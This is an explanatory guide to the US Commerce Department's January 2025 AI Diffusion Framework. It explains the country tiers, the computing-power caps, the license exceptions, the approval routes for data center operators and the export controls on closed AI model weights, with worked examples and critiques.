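# BIS Guidance and FAQs on the January 2025 AI Diffusion Framework

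## What did BIS publish in January 2025, and what rule was it explaining?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, is a US regulation that controls exports of advanced AI chips and the trained parameters, or "weights", of the most powerful closed AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses, announced it on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later.

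BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the rule, is 41 pages long. BIS also issued a press release, a web page with frequently asked questions (FAQs) and a dashboard, and held an online briefing. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, BIS announced the rule's rescission and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text remained in the regulations, however, and CustomsMobile, a website that republishes them, still carried a passage on the country caps in August 2026.

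### The licensing terms

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover shipments out of the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The regulations also cover many foreign-made chips, because BIS claims authority over chips made abroad with US technology or software.

Every controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The relevant chips fall under ECCN 3A090.a, and the computers and boards containing them fall under 4A090.a, with some related entries ending in ".z". A chip meets the 3A090.a threshold if its total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

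A license is BIS's permission for a transaction, and the exporter has to apply for it. A license exception lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying. The framework added or widened several exceptions, including AIA (for listed partner countries), LPP (for small yearly quantities) and ACA (for chips outside the most powerful data-center class).

When an exporter does need to apply, a lot depends on the review policy. The rule contains three, and BIS did not define them in it. In ordinary licensing usage they mean roughly this:

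- Presumption of approval: BIS expects to grant the license unless its reviewers find a reason to refuse.
- Presumption of denial: BIS expects to refuse, but the applicant can try to show that the case deserves a license.
- Policy of denial: BIS refuses, and the applicant has no presumption to rebut.

All three appear in BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Applications for most countries would be reviewed under a presumption of approval until the country reached its allocation, and under a policy of denial after that. Applications for arms-embargoed countries would face a presumption of denial at any quantity. Read literally, these policies have the odd result that a buyer in a friendly country that had used up its allocation would face a firmer refusal than a buyer in China.

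It's not clear that BIS meant much by the difference between a "policy of denial" and a "presumption of denial". In an overview passage of the rule, BIS used "presumption of denial" for certain large quantities of chips. The law firm Gibson Dunn's alert, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), uses the same phrase in its summary table for applications above the cap. But the operative regulatory text, which is the wording that counts, uses "policy of denial".

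The framework was an interim final rule. An agency normally proposes a rule, takes comments and then issues the final version, but an interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects comments. BIS could issue one because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such actions from the usual requirements for notice, comment and a delayed effective date.

### A license requirement for every country

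Earlier chip controls covered fewer countries. In October 2022 BIS required licenses to export chips to China and to certain blacklisted entities. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, its lists of countries that raise national-security, missile-technology or arms-embargo concerns. The requirement did not cover close allies and many other countries.

The framework replaced this with a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS had justified the earlier controls by arguing that even small numbers of chips could help certain foreign militaries and intelligence services. Now it was also worried about clusters of chips elsewhere that were large enough to train frontier models and open to diversion or theft. The framework placed no new restriction on using AI models remotely, through an application or a programming interface.

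How much the worldwide requirement mattered in practice depended on which of three groups a country belonged to.

The listed partner countries are the United States and 18 others. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion of advanced technology and their firms could use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies there could generally get chips without a license after certifying that they met certain conditions. Any license application they still had to make would be reviewed with a presumption of approval.

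The arms-embargoed destinations are Country Group D:5 and Macau. D:5 includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS did not change its strict rules for these destinations.

All remaining countries were capped. Gibson Dunn noted that this group included some NATO and EU members, Israel and Singapore, as well as countries that US licensing officials have often treated as evasion risks. Each capped country had an allocation of computing power, and BIS would presume approval only up to that amount.

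Commentators usually call these groups Tier 1, Tier 3 and Tier 2 respectively. BIS did not use the word "tier" in its January press release or on its web page. In the rule's preamble and licensing provisions, it referred to the groups with cross-references such as "paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740", so searching those provisions for "Tier 2" finds nothing. Gibson Dunn was using the labels by 30 January, and applied them to companies as well as countries.

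### Headquarters and parent companies

Companies were sorted because BIS determined which policy applied by looking at the delivery address and at where the recipient and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company has a subsidiary in Germany. Although Germany is a listed partner, BIS would review an application to send advanced chips to that subsidiary under a presumption of denial. If the parent were Brazilian, the subsidiary could not receive chips under the exception for listed partners, because Brazil is a capped country. To explain its concern, BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required.

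BIS first applied the headquarters test in November 2023, before the framework, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*). For the most powerful chips, the January 2025 rule moved that requirement out of a separate end-user provision. BIS later had to confirm, in guidance of 31 May 2026, that the requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

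Some shipments still fell under two licensing policies. A presumption of approval covers shipments to a listed partner country *or* to a company headquartered in one, while the allocation policy covers shipments to a capped country *or* to a company headquartered in one. Both policies therefore cover shipments to the Brazilian company's German subsidiary and to an American company's data center in Brazil. BIS did not say which policy takes priority. The closest the FAQs come to an answer is an example in which chips licensed to an ordinary company count against the "host country", but BIS did not specify where that company was headquartered.

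### The explanatory materials and their legal weight

In its 13 January press release, BIS summarized the framework as a three-part strategy of chip controls, model-weight controls and security conditions. It also quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and two senior Commerce officials. The release is the most readable of the January documents, but it has no legal force.

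BIS posted its web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), before the Federal Register published the rule. The page contained a short summary, the FAQs, a "Country Allocation Dashboard" dated 15 January, and links to the press release and to two officials' speeches. BIS warned on the page that if it differed from the published rule, the Federal Register version "controls". Exporters could therefore use the FAQs to understand the rule, but could not safely rely on an answer that conflicted with the rule's text.

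Still, the rule itself gives the page two uses. The regulatory text directs readers there to find out whether a country has used up its allocation, and the preamble allows developers to rely on guidance "published on BIS's website" in determining whether their model weights are controlled. The dashboard served the first purpose, but the January page had no guidance for the second.

The briefing took place online on 15 January, from noon to 1 p.m. Eastern time. In its notice, *Public Briefing on Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS promised a summary for the public record under docket number BIS-2025-0001. That summary is hard to find. As of 17 May 2025, the Federal Register's entry for the framework (BIS, 2025) showed 67 public comments in the docket but no supporting documents. BIS linked from the web page to a video of the briefing by Deputy Assistant Secretary Julia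 Khersonsky. Her explanations may help show what the agency intended, but they do not amend the regulation.

BIS also published another set of FAQs that month, different from those on the framework's own page. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) mentions these companion FAQs on advanced computing and discusses them together with a separate "due diligence" rule that took effect on 16 January.

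### What the FAQs covered

Stored copies of the page preserve seven groups of answers without the questions. By subject, they are:

1. Why BIS set allocations for three years, and why it gave no figures for later years.
2. The kinds of security requirement involved, including ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and personnel.
3. When the rule took effect and when companies had to comply.
4. Which companies could apply for UVEU or NVEU status, the two approvals for data center operators.
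5. Where BIS would report progress towards the country allocations.
6. How allocations for approved operators related to those for countries.
7. Which party should apply when different companies own the chips, the building and the security systems.

The answers on the three-year allocations, eligibility and who should apply repeat the rule's preamble almost word for word. The answer on how company and country allocations related is more useful because BIS worked through an example with an imaginary company, "ABC".

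None of the seven FAQs covers ACA, LPP or the controls on model weights. BIS explained LPP and model weights in both the press release and the rule, but it explained ACA only in the rule.

BIS does not seem to have filled the gap afterwards. A later copy of its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), with a dashboard updated on 10 February, has the same seven groups of answers. However, BIS had corrected the start date for counting exports against country allocations from 1 January to 13 January 2025.

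### When the obligations began

The timing answer separates the date on which the rule became law from the dates on which companies had to obey it. BIS gave the compliance periods as 120 and 365 days from publication, which produce the calendar dates in the rule:

| Date | Effect |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule takes effect |
| 15 January 2025 | The Federal Register publishes it |
| 15 May 2025 | General compliance begins; public comments close |
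| 16 June 2025 | Last day to complete certain shipments already on their way on 15 May |
| 15 January 2026 | Compliance begins for three security paragraphs |

In the FAQ, BIS described the rule as effective "upon publication", which would mean 15 January, but the published rule has an effective date of 13 January. According to the page's warning, 13 January is correct.

The three delayed paragraphs are numbers 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, the list of conditions for approved data centers (BIS, 2025). Paragraph 14 required data centers to meet security standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general baseline for cloud services, and to have no windows in core server areas. Paragraph 15 required operators to keep controlled model weights on dedicated devices and limit how quickly data could leave through any connection to them. Paragraph 18 required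 vetting of staff and a program against insider threats. These requirements were demanding, which is probably why BIS allowed an extra eight months for them.

BIS added in the FAQ that some parts of the rule, "such as the license exceptions and authorizations", were available at once to companies that could move quickly. These could help exporters even before the new license requirements took effect, because exports to many countries in groups D:1 and D:4 had needed licenses since 2023. A new exception for chip manufacturing, or approval as a data center operator, could spare exporters from applying for licenses under those older controls.

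The four-month delay was meant to give everyone else time to study the rule and comment on it before having to comply. But the comment period closed the same day compliance began, so BIS left itself no time to revise the rule in response to the last comments before companies had to follow it.

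## How were the country caps counted, and which shipments escaped them?

BIS set the country caps in TPP instead of numbers of chips, so a country gained nothing by buying fewer, faster ones. The formula for TPP is in the technical notes to ECCN 3A090, an entry that BIS rewrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is most of what a chip does when it runs a neural network. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working with. Many chips work faster with shorter numbers, so exporters use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP.

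Take Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips when BIS wrote the rule. The fastest version can do about 989 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989 × 8, or about 15,830. (Nvidia's headline speed for the chip is twice as high, because it assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications. BIS's formula doesn't allow for this.) Dividing the rule's main thresholds by 15,830 gives:

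| Threshold | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of an LPP shipment | 3.2 million | 200 |
| LPP limit per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |

The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the same rounded figures for the last three. Harithas (2025) put the country allocation at 49,901 H100s and the LPP limit at 1,699 in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS.

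These numbers fall quickly with newer chips. Harithas calculated that 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s, and that the LPP limit would allow fewer than 500 GB300s. The total computing power is the same in each case, but a country with a fixed allocation would fall further behind the leading AI companies, whose clusters were growing every year.

### How BIS counted

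Each capped country had a single allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. Under the regulatory text, BIS adds up the TPP of the advanced AI chips it has licensed to a country since the start of 2025 and ignores anything exported earlier. Once the total reaches 790 million, BIS reviews applications under a policy of denial instead of a presumption of approval.

Exporters had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract to each application, but the order could be conditional on getting the license. They also had to state the total TPP and file a separate application for each capped country. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on the purchase order, according to CustomsMobile, and the license would generally last a year. BIS probably wanted to stop companies from tying up a country's allocation with speculative applications, since the allocation was first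 come, first served.

BIS described the count differently in other places:

- In one passage of the preamble, BIS said it would total the chips licensed "in a given calendar year". That sounds like an annual cap, but the regulatory text has a single running total.
- Elsewhere in the preamble, and in the press release, BIS referred to chips *exported* instead of chips *licensed*. The difference matters for a country like Poland, where exporters didn't need a license until 15 May 2025. A shipment to Poland that March would count as an export, but BIS would never have licensed it. Going by the regulatory text, it wouldn't use up any of Poland's allocation.

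BIS also called the allocation a "permitted cumulative installed base", which is misleading because an installed base is normally all the equipment in use at a given time. A country's count started at zero even if it already had 30,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The count included chips that BIS had licensed but that had not yet been delivered. It excluded chips that arrived under a license exception or went to approved data center operators.

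The preamble has a rule that fits the phrase better, under which chips stop counting after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". However, the regulatory text on country allocations has no such rule, and BIS planned to track the allocations using purchase orders, which don't show whether a chip has failed. Including resale is also odd, because a chip resold within the same country is still there. The resale might need its own license, and the chip could then be counted again immediately.

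The phrase does make clear that the 790 million wasn't renewed each year. A country that used it all in 2025 would have to wait until 2028, unless its government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips. BIS could then raise the allocation by up to 100%. The White House said governments signing these arrangements would align their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. BIS left a list in Supplement No. 5 for the countries that had signed, but it was empty when the rule was published. An exporter who wanted more than the allocation could include contact details for suitable foreign officials in the license application, and BIS and other agencies could approach them.

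### The dashboard and the years after 2027

The dashboard was meant to show exporters how much of an allocation remained. BIS described it as a table of each country's allocation and the "TPP licensed to date", and said in the FAQs that it would update progress regularly. The table was in a separate PDF, so the web page doesn't show whether BIS had licensed anything against the caps by the February update.

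A dashboard like this would only have been useful if BIS updated it often. A single large license could use up much of a country's allocation, and an exporter negotiating a sale could not know about other pending applications.

In the FAQ on the three-year period, BIS said a "three-year roadmap" would give industry predictability while limiting the spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters. It gave no figures for later years because national security requirements, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing. BIS took this answer from a preamble passage about approved data center operators, whose allocations rose over time. The word "roadmap" doesn't suit the country allocation, which was one number for all three years.

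BIS said it would review later allocations annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, and that its licensing policies would continue unless it changed the regulations. But the 790 million cap was explicitly for 2025 to 2027, so it's unclear what an exporter should have expected in January 2028 if BIS hadn't set a new one.

### Small orders under LPP

License Exception LPP was the main way for an ordinary buyer to get chips without using up the country's allocation. It was open to buyers almost anywhere, except in arms-embargoed destinations or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. The process had four steps:

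1. The buyer certifies to the exporter that it knows the chips are coming under LPP, won't pass them to prohibited users or uses, and hasn't already received 26.9 million TPP under LPP that calendar year.
2. If the shipment reaches 3.2 million TPP, the exporter emails BIS before sending it. The exporter doesn't have to wait for a reply.
3. Within 30 days of the export, the exporter sends BIS a copy of the buyer's certification.
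4. When the buyer reaches 26.9 million TPP for the year, it notifies BIS.

The limit covers shipments from all exporters combined, so a buyer can't get more chips by using several suppliers. It can't get more by using several subsidiaries either, because the regulatory text defines the buyer as the "ultimate parent entity" that owns the chips. The preamble refers only to the entity that owns them, which would be easier to get around. Buyers headquartered in listed partner countries have some flexibility. For example, if an American company buys chips for a Brazilian university to operate, the company can count them against the university's limit instead of its own.

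LPP covers only exports and reexports made directly to the buyer. It doesn't cover transfers within a country, and BIS said in the preamble that exporters couldn't use it for sales through distributors. This would be awkward for small buyers, who often order from a local reseller.

The certification also has a gap. According to the preamble, buyers must certify that the new order won't take them over the limit, but the certification text in the regulation only requires them to state that they haven't reached it yet. A buyer that had received 26 million TPP could truthfully sign this and order another 10 million. The shipment would still break the rule, but the exporter might not find out from the form.

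LPP shipments appear not to have counted toward the country cap. BIS said in its press release that low-volume orders "do not count against country-level allocations". The press release isn't law, but the regulatory text supports it, because BIS totals chips that it has licensed and LPP shipments don't need a license. The preamble doesn't directly address the question for LPP, though it does for the manufacturing exception.

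The LPP exception made the country caps looser than they look. Thirty buyers using their full LPP limits in one year would receive 807 million TPP between them, more than their country's entire three-year allocation. Each buyer would struggle to build a large cluster this way, but the country as a whole could end up with far more than 50,000 H100s.

### The other exceptions

License Exception ACA covers the less powerful 3A090.b chips, including versions for data centers. It also covers chips that reach the 3A090.a performance threshold but that their makers don't design or market for data centers, such as high-end gaming cards. The H100 fits neither category, because it exceeds the threshold and Nvidia sells it for data centers. Companies use chips like it to build the large training clusters that worried BIS.

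Before the framework, ACA applied to exports to Country Groups D:1 and D:4. BIS extended it to the whole world, apart from arms-embargoed destinations and companies with headquarters or parents there. Without this change, exporters would have needed a license under the new worldwide requirement to send gaming cards to countries like Poland.

License Exception ACM let private companies outside arms-embargoed destinations receive chips to develop, produce or store them. For example, a factory in Malaysia could package chips for a customer elsewhere but couldn't use them to train a model. BIS said these shipments didn't count toward the caps. Exporters had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each facility and update those records at least every six months.

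License Exception AIA served listed partner countries, which had no caps. Chip sales to these countries still carried conditions, although the White House claimed that "no restrictions" applied. Buyers had to certify that, without BIS's permission, they wouldn't send the chips on to companies outside the listed partners or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. Exporters had to send BIS the certification once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

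### Two purchases in one country

Suppose a Brazilian university wants 1,000 H100s and a Brazilian cloud company wants 20,000.

The university's order comes to about 15.8 million TPP, which is within the LPP limit. The university signs the certification and buys directly from the exporter, who notifies BIS before shipping because the order is above 3.2 million TPP. The university can buy about 700 more H100s that year, and Brazil's allocation is unaffected. Many universities are public, however, and BIS didn't address whether the government counts as their "ultimate parent entity". If it does, all of Brazil's federal universities might have to share one limit.

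The cloud company's order comes to about 317 million TPP, nearly 12 times the LPP limit. Unless the company becomes an approved data center operator, its supplier would have to apply for a license and attach a purchase order. BIS would presume approval if enough of the allocation was left. The order would use 40% of the full allocation, so two orders of that size would fit but a third wouldn't. BIS didn't say whether it would approve part of an order that crossed the cap or refuse all of it.

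After these two purchases, Brazil would have 21,000 new H100s, of which BIS would count 20,000.

### Were the caps a good idea?

Harithas argued that the caps could reduce US influence over the countries that most wanted its chips. He used projections from the research firm SemiAnalysis to show how much those countries planned to build. Malaysia's data center capacity was projected to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. India had about 3 gigawatts planned, and the Emirati group G42/Khazna had long-term plans for 5 gigawatts across the Middle East. For comparison, 50,000 H100s need very roughly 70 megawatts, assuming each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. These countries would therefore mostly have had to fill their new data centers through approved operators, many of them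 American.

Harithas expected the governments to accept this in public while looking for ways to depend less on the United States. They might develop their own mid-range chips, or build on open models, many of which are Chinese. He didn't think China could simply supply the hardware instead, because Huawei's chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and China couldn't make enough of them. He was mainly predicting a gradual drift over many years, which is hard to test. His more concrete point was that developers had borrowed heavily to build these facilities, and even short delays in getting chips could leave them with loan payments and no revenue.

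He also acknowledged that some countries would gain. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a license for any advanced chip, and LPP would let them make small purchases without one.

Other critics focused on the rule's design. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out that India and the Solomon Islands got the same allocation, and predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS. The Semiconductor Industry Association said the rule was so complicated and far-reaching that it would damage the US chip industry's long-term competitiveness, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

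BIS argued in the preamble that any export of advanced chips creates some risk of theft or diversion, and that training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of chips. Capping the total would therefore reduce the risk of diversion and keep the largest clusters in safer places, while still letting companies in capped countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The caps would also push companies to meet BIS's security standards, since approved operators could get many more chips. BIS also argued that slowing the spread of each generation of models would give governments time to understand its risks.

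The caps probably would not have stopped these countries from training frontier models at first. BIS set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training operations. A company using a country's entire allocation of 50,000 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could reach that threshold in about two months. BIS was relying on the frontier moving well beyond 10^26 by 2027, which was reasonable because leading developers were increasing their training compute several-fold each year.

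The diversion argument looks stronger. Harithas reported, for example, that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. An American official could reasonably worry about who would benefit from unlimited chip sales there. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* that smugglers had already moved substantial quantities of restricted chips into China. It also argued that existing controls were working, noting that only three of the 29 known models trained at the scale of GPT-4 were Chinese in January 2025.

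None of this explains why every capped country should get the same amount, regardless of its size or its record on smuggling. BIS also didn't say how it arrived at 790 million. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which didn't defend that number, wanted a streamlined successor to the rule, with strict import limits for countries that failed to uphold US controls. Harithas similarly suggested higher allocations for countries that had invested heavily in AI data centers and agreed to step up enforcement. BIS took a step toward this by offering to double the allocation in return for government assurances, but even the doubled cap was the same for India as for the Solomon Islands.

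## Who could become an approved data center operator, and how were closed model weights controlled?

A company that wanted tens of thousands of advanced AI chips in a capped country could avoid the cap by getting BIS approval in advance. BIS already had a validated end user (VEU) program for trusted foreign buyers and had opened it to data centers in October 2024. The framework divided the data center approval into Universal Validated End User (UVEU) and National Validated End User (NVEU). Suppliers could ship to either kind of operator without individual licenses, and the chips didn't count toward the host country's cap.

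| | UVEU | NVEU |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed partner country | Companies from anywhere except arms-embargoed destinations |
| What one approval covered | Data centers in any country that wasn't arms-embargoed | Data centers in one country |
| Limit on chips | Percentages of the company's worldwide computing power | A fixed amount of TPP per company, per country |

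A German company could apply for either status, but a Brazilian company could only become an NVEU.

The UVEU process was the lighter of the two. BIS would decide on a complete application within 30 days, "as appropriate", and couldn't add conditions beyond its standard list. Once approved, a company had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a data center in a new location and 60 days before it moved chips between countries. BIS could still require licenses for those transfers or set extra conditions for entering a country.

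BIS set itself no deadline for reviewing NVEU applications and could add requirements depending on the country. It asked for a list of the data center's current and potential customers, and for an explanation of how the operator would show that the chips hadn't left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server and return.

It's unclear whether an NVEU also needed assurances from its host government. BIS wrote in the main regulation that the United States "may" seek these assurances before approving an NVEU, but its list of conditions for operators requires an arrangement between the two governments. BIS hadn't yet listed any country as having given assurances, so if the arrangement was required, the NVEU route may have been closed to everyone at first.

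### How many chips could an approved operator have?

A UVEU's limits depended on all the advanced AI chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- It could put no more than 25% of its computing power outside the listed partner countries.
- It could put no more than 7% in any one of those other countries.
- If it was American, it could put no more than 50% outside the United States.

An American company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It can have up to 250,000 in capped countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it needs at least four such countries to use its full share. The 70,000 limit is higher than a capped country's whole allocation of 50,000.

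The percentage limits were much more restrictive for small companies. A European cloud company with 10,000 H100s and UVEU status could put only 700 in Brazil, less than half of what one buyer could receive in a year under LPP. It would do better as an NVEU, because the percentage limits applied only to UVEUs.

NVEUs had a fixed allocation that rose every quarter until the start of 2027:

| Period | TPP per company, per country | Approximate number of H100s |
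|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Each NVEU's allocation started below the country cap of 790 million TPP but ended at more than six times the cap. BIS aimed to keep each NVEU about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to need. It did not limit the number of NVEUs in a country, so five in Malaysia could together have had 1.6 million H100s in 2027.

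The term "installed base" makes more sense here than for the country caps, because the regulatory text let an NVEU stop counting chips it had lost, broken, moved or resold. Operators had to report these changes to BIS twice a year.

### Company ABC

The BIS FAQs use an imaginary company, ABC, to explain how company allocations relate to country allocations. At first, ABC has no VEU approval, so its suppliers need licenses, and any TPP that BIS approves counts against the host country's allocation. Once ABC becomes an NVEU, its suppliers no longer need licenses, and ABC gets its own allocation, separate from the country's.

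BIS didn't explain what happens to TPP it has already licensed to a company that later becomes an NVEU. Suppose ABC received 20,000 H100s under licenses, using up 40% of its country's allocation, and became an NVEU in 2026. Other buyers could use that 40% if it went back to the country. But the regulatory text has no provision for subtracting licensed chips from a country's total when their owner's status changes, so the country probably doesn't get it back.

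ABC may also be worse off, because its new allocation covers its installed base in the country and BIS didn't exempt chips that had arrived under a license. If those chips count, BIS would count the same 20,000 H100s against both the country and the company. A government that noticed this would want its big data center companies to get NVEU approval before buying their chips.

### Which company had to apply?

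Several companies often share a data center. One might own the building, another the chips, and a third might run them. BIS wrote in the FAQs that the owner of the chips should apply for approval. An owner that couldn't certify everything itself had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could require written assurances from them.

The regulatory text is stricter than the FAQs and requires the owner to provide assurances from the other companies. If a different company operates the chips, that company needs its own authorization. BIS explained this in the preamble but left it out of the FAQs, so a chip owner relying on the FAQs could have applied alone and then found that its operator wasn't approved.

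The regulatory text also requires the operator to have the same type of authorization as the owner, which makes some partnerships difficult. If an American UVEU owns chips in Malaysia, it can't hire a Malaysian company to operate them, because a Malaysian company can't become a UVEU. Both companies would have to get NVEU status for Malaysia instead.

### The security conditions

The FAQs cover security in one line, which lists five types of requirement and ends with "etc." The full conditions, in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, run to 19 paragraphs. Behind the five items are roughly these requirements:

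- Ownership security: The operator has to be free of ownership, control or influence from arms-embargoed destinations. BIS would assess this using the US government's rules for contractors that handle classified information.
- FedRAMP High: An accredited outside assessor has to confirm compliance every year. The operator also needs protection against tampering with chips or seizing them, and either roving guards or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
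- AI-specific cybersecurity: The operator has to log how customers use its systems, follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI, and protect every interface through which someone could copy model weights.
- Supply chain security: The operator can't depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in arms-embargoed destinations. It has to track its chips in transit, report any theft within 30 days, and dispose of old chips safely.
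- Personnel security: The operator can't give unescorted access to people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed destination. People who have worked for companies from those places need extra vetting.

If someone could extract a model's weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator must restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined set of functions, such as answering queries. For a model with one terabyte of weights, this applies to any interface faster than about 63 kilobytes per second, which includes almost every ordinary network connection.

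Some of the most demanding conditions were covered only by the "etc." Operators could have no ties, including joint research, to any organization that met BIS's definition of a "military end user" or "military-intelligence end user". Even non-American operators had to follow US limits on investing in Chinese technology. Operators were also responsible for keeping their chips from supporting censorship or unlawful surveillance.

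Approved operators needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced models outside the listed partner countries. Without it, an NVEU with 320,000 H100s in Malaysia could use them to train smaller models or rent them out for running models, but it couldn't train a frontier model there.

### Which model weights needed a license?

BIS defined "the most advanced models" in the other half of the framework, the control on model weights. It worried more about weights than chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere almost instantly. Anyone who has the weights can run the model indefinitely and can more easily remove the safeguards its developer built in.

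BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. This includes the mathematical operations in fine-tuning as well as in the original training, but excludes the work of collecting data. In a technical note to the entry, BIS gave a formula for a simple network with N weights, trained on D pieces of data:

Training operations = 6 × N × D

In a network with N weights, each piece of data takes 2N operations going forward through the network and another 4N going back, when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. Developers use the same formula as an approximation for large language models. A model with 1 trillion weights takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), just under the threshold, and would exceed it with 17 trillion.

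BIS also tried to stop developers from training a small model on a large model's output to get around the threshold. If more than 10% of a model's training uses unpublished data from a single other model, the developer has to add the operations that generated the data to the new model's total. If the other model's weights are unpublished, the developer also has to add the operations used to train it. So if a company trains a closed model with 10^26 operations, and then uses its unpublished answers for more than 10% of the training of a smaller model with 10^25, BIS would control both.

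### Open models and the moving threshold

ECCN 4E091 doesn't cover published model weights, however powerful the model is. Other people can also fine-tune a published model without bringing the new version under the control, as long as they add no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever is higher.

In the preamble, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25. The difference could matter for a published model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. If a company fine-tunes it with another 2.3 × 10^25, the total is above 10^26, and the new version is exempt under the control entry but not under the preamble. The entry is the operative text, so the new version should be exempt.

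Published models from anyone, including Chinese companies, can also raise the threshold for closed models. The entry requires an estimate of how many operations it would take to match the best published model on a range of benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. If the estimate is 3 × 10^26, closed models trained with fewer operations than that no longer need a license. The threshold can't fall again if training methods improve, because BIS wanted exporters to have some certainty.

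Exporters could make this judgment themselves using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if those bodies had published any. Otherwise, they could ask BIS to classify the model.

BIS described this exclusion in the preamble as covering closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry compares numbers of training operations instead. A developer with secret, highly efficient methods might use fewer operations than the estimate to train a model that is better than any open one, and BIS would still exempt it.

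BIS did not control open model weights, for several reasons. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups can use open models to study safety, and small companies can use them to build products that need expertise the leading developers lack, such as translation apps. Once an open model is available, there is also little reason to steal a weaker closed one.

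It is still a little strange that a developer could post its weights online for anyone, including people in China, but would need a license to send them privately to a hospital in Poland.

### Licenses and the AIA exception

BIS gave three different accounts of how it would review license applications for weights:

- In one passage of the preamble, it would presume denial for *every* application.
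- In another, it would presume approval for listed partner countries and denial for everywhere else.
- In the regulatory text, it would presume denial for recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed partner countries. There is no stated policy for other recipients.

Companies from listed partner countries could usually use License Exception AIA to keep controlled weights in any country that wasn't arms-embargoed, as long as the facility met the requirements in the three security paragraphs with the delayed deadline. The facility didn't have to belong to an approved operator.

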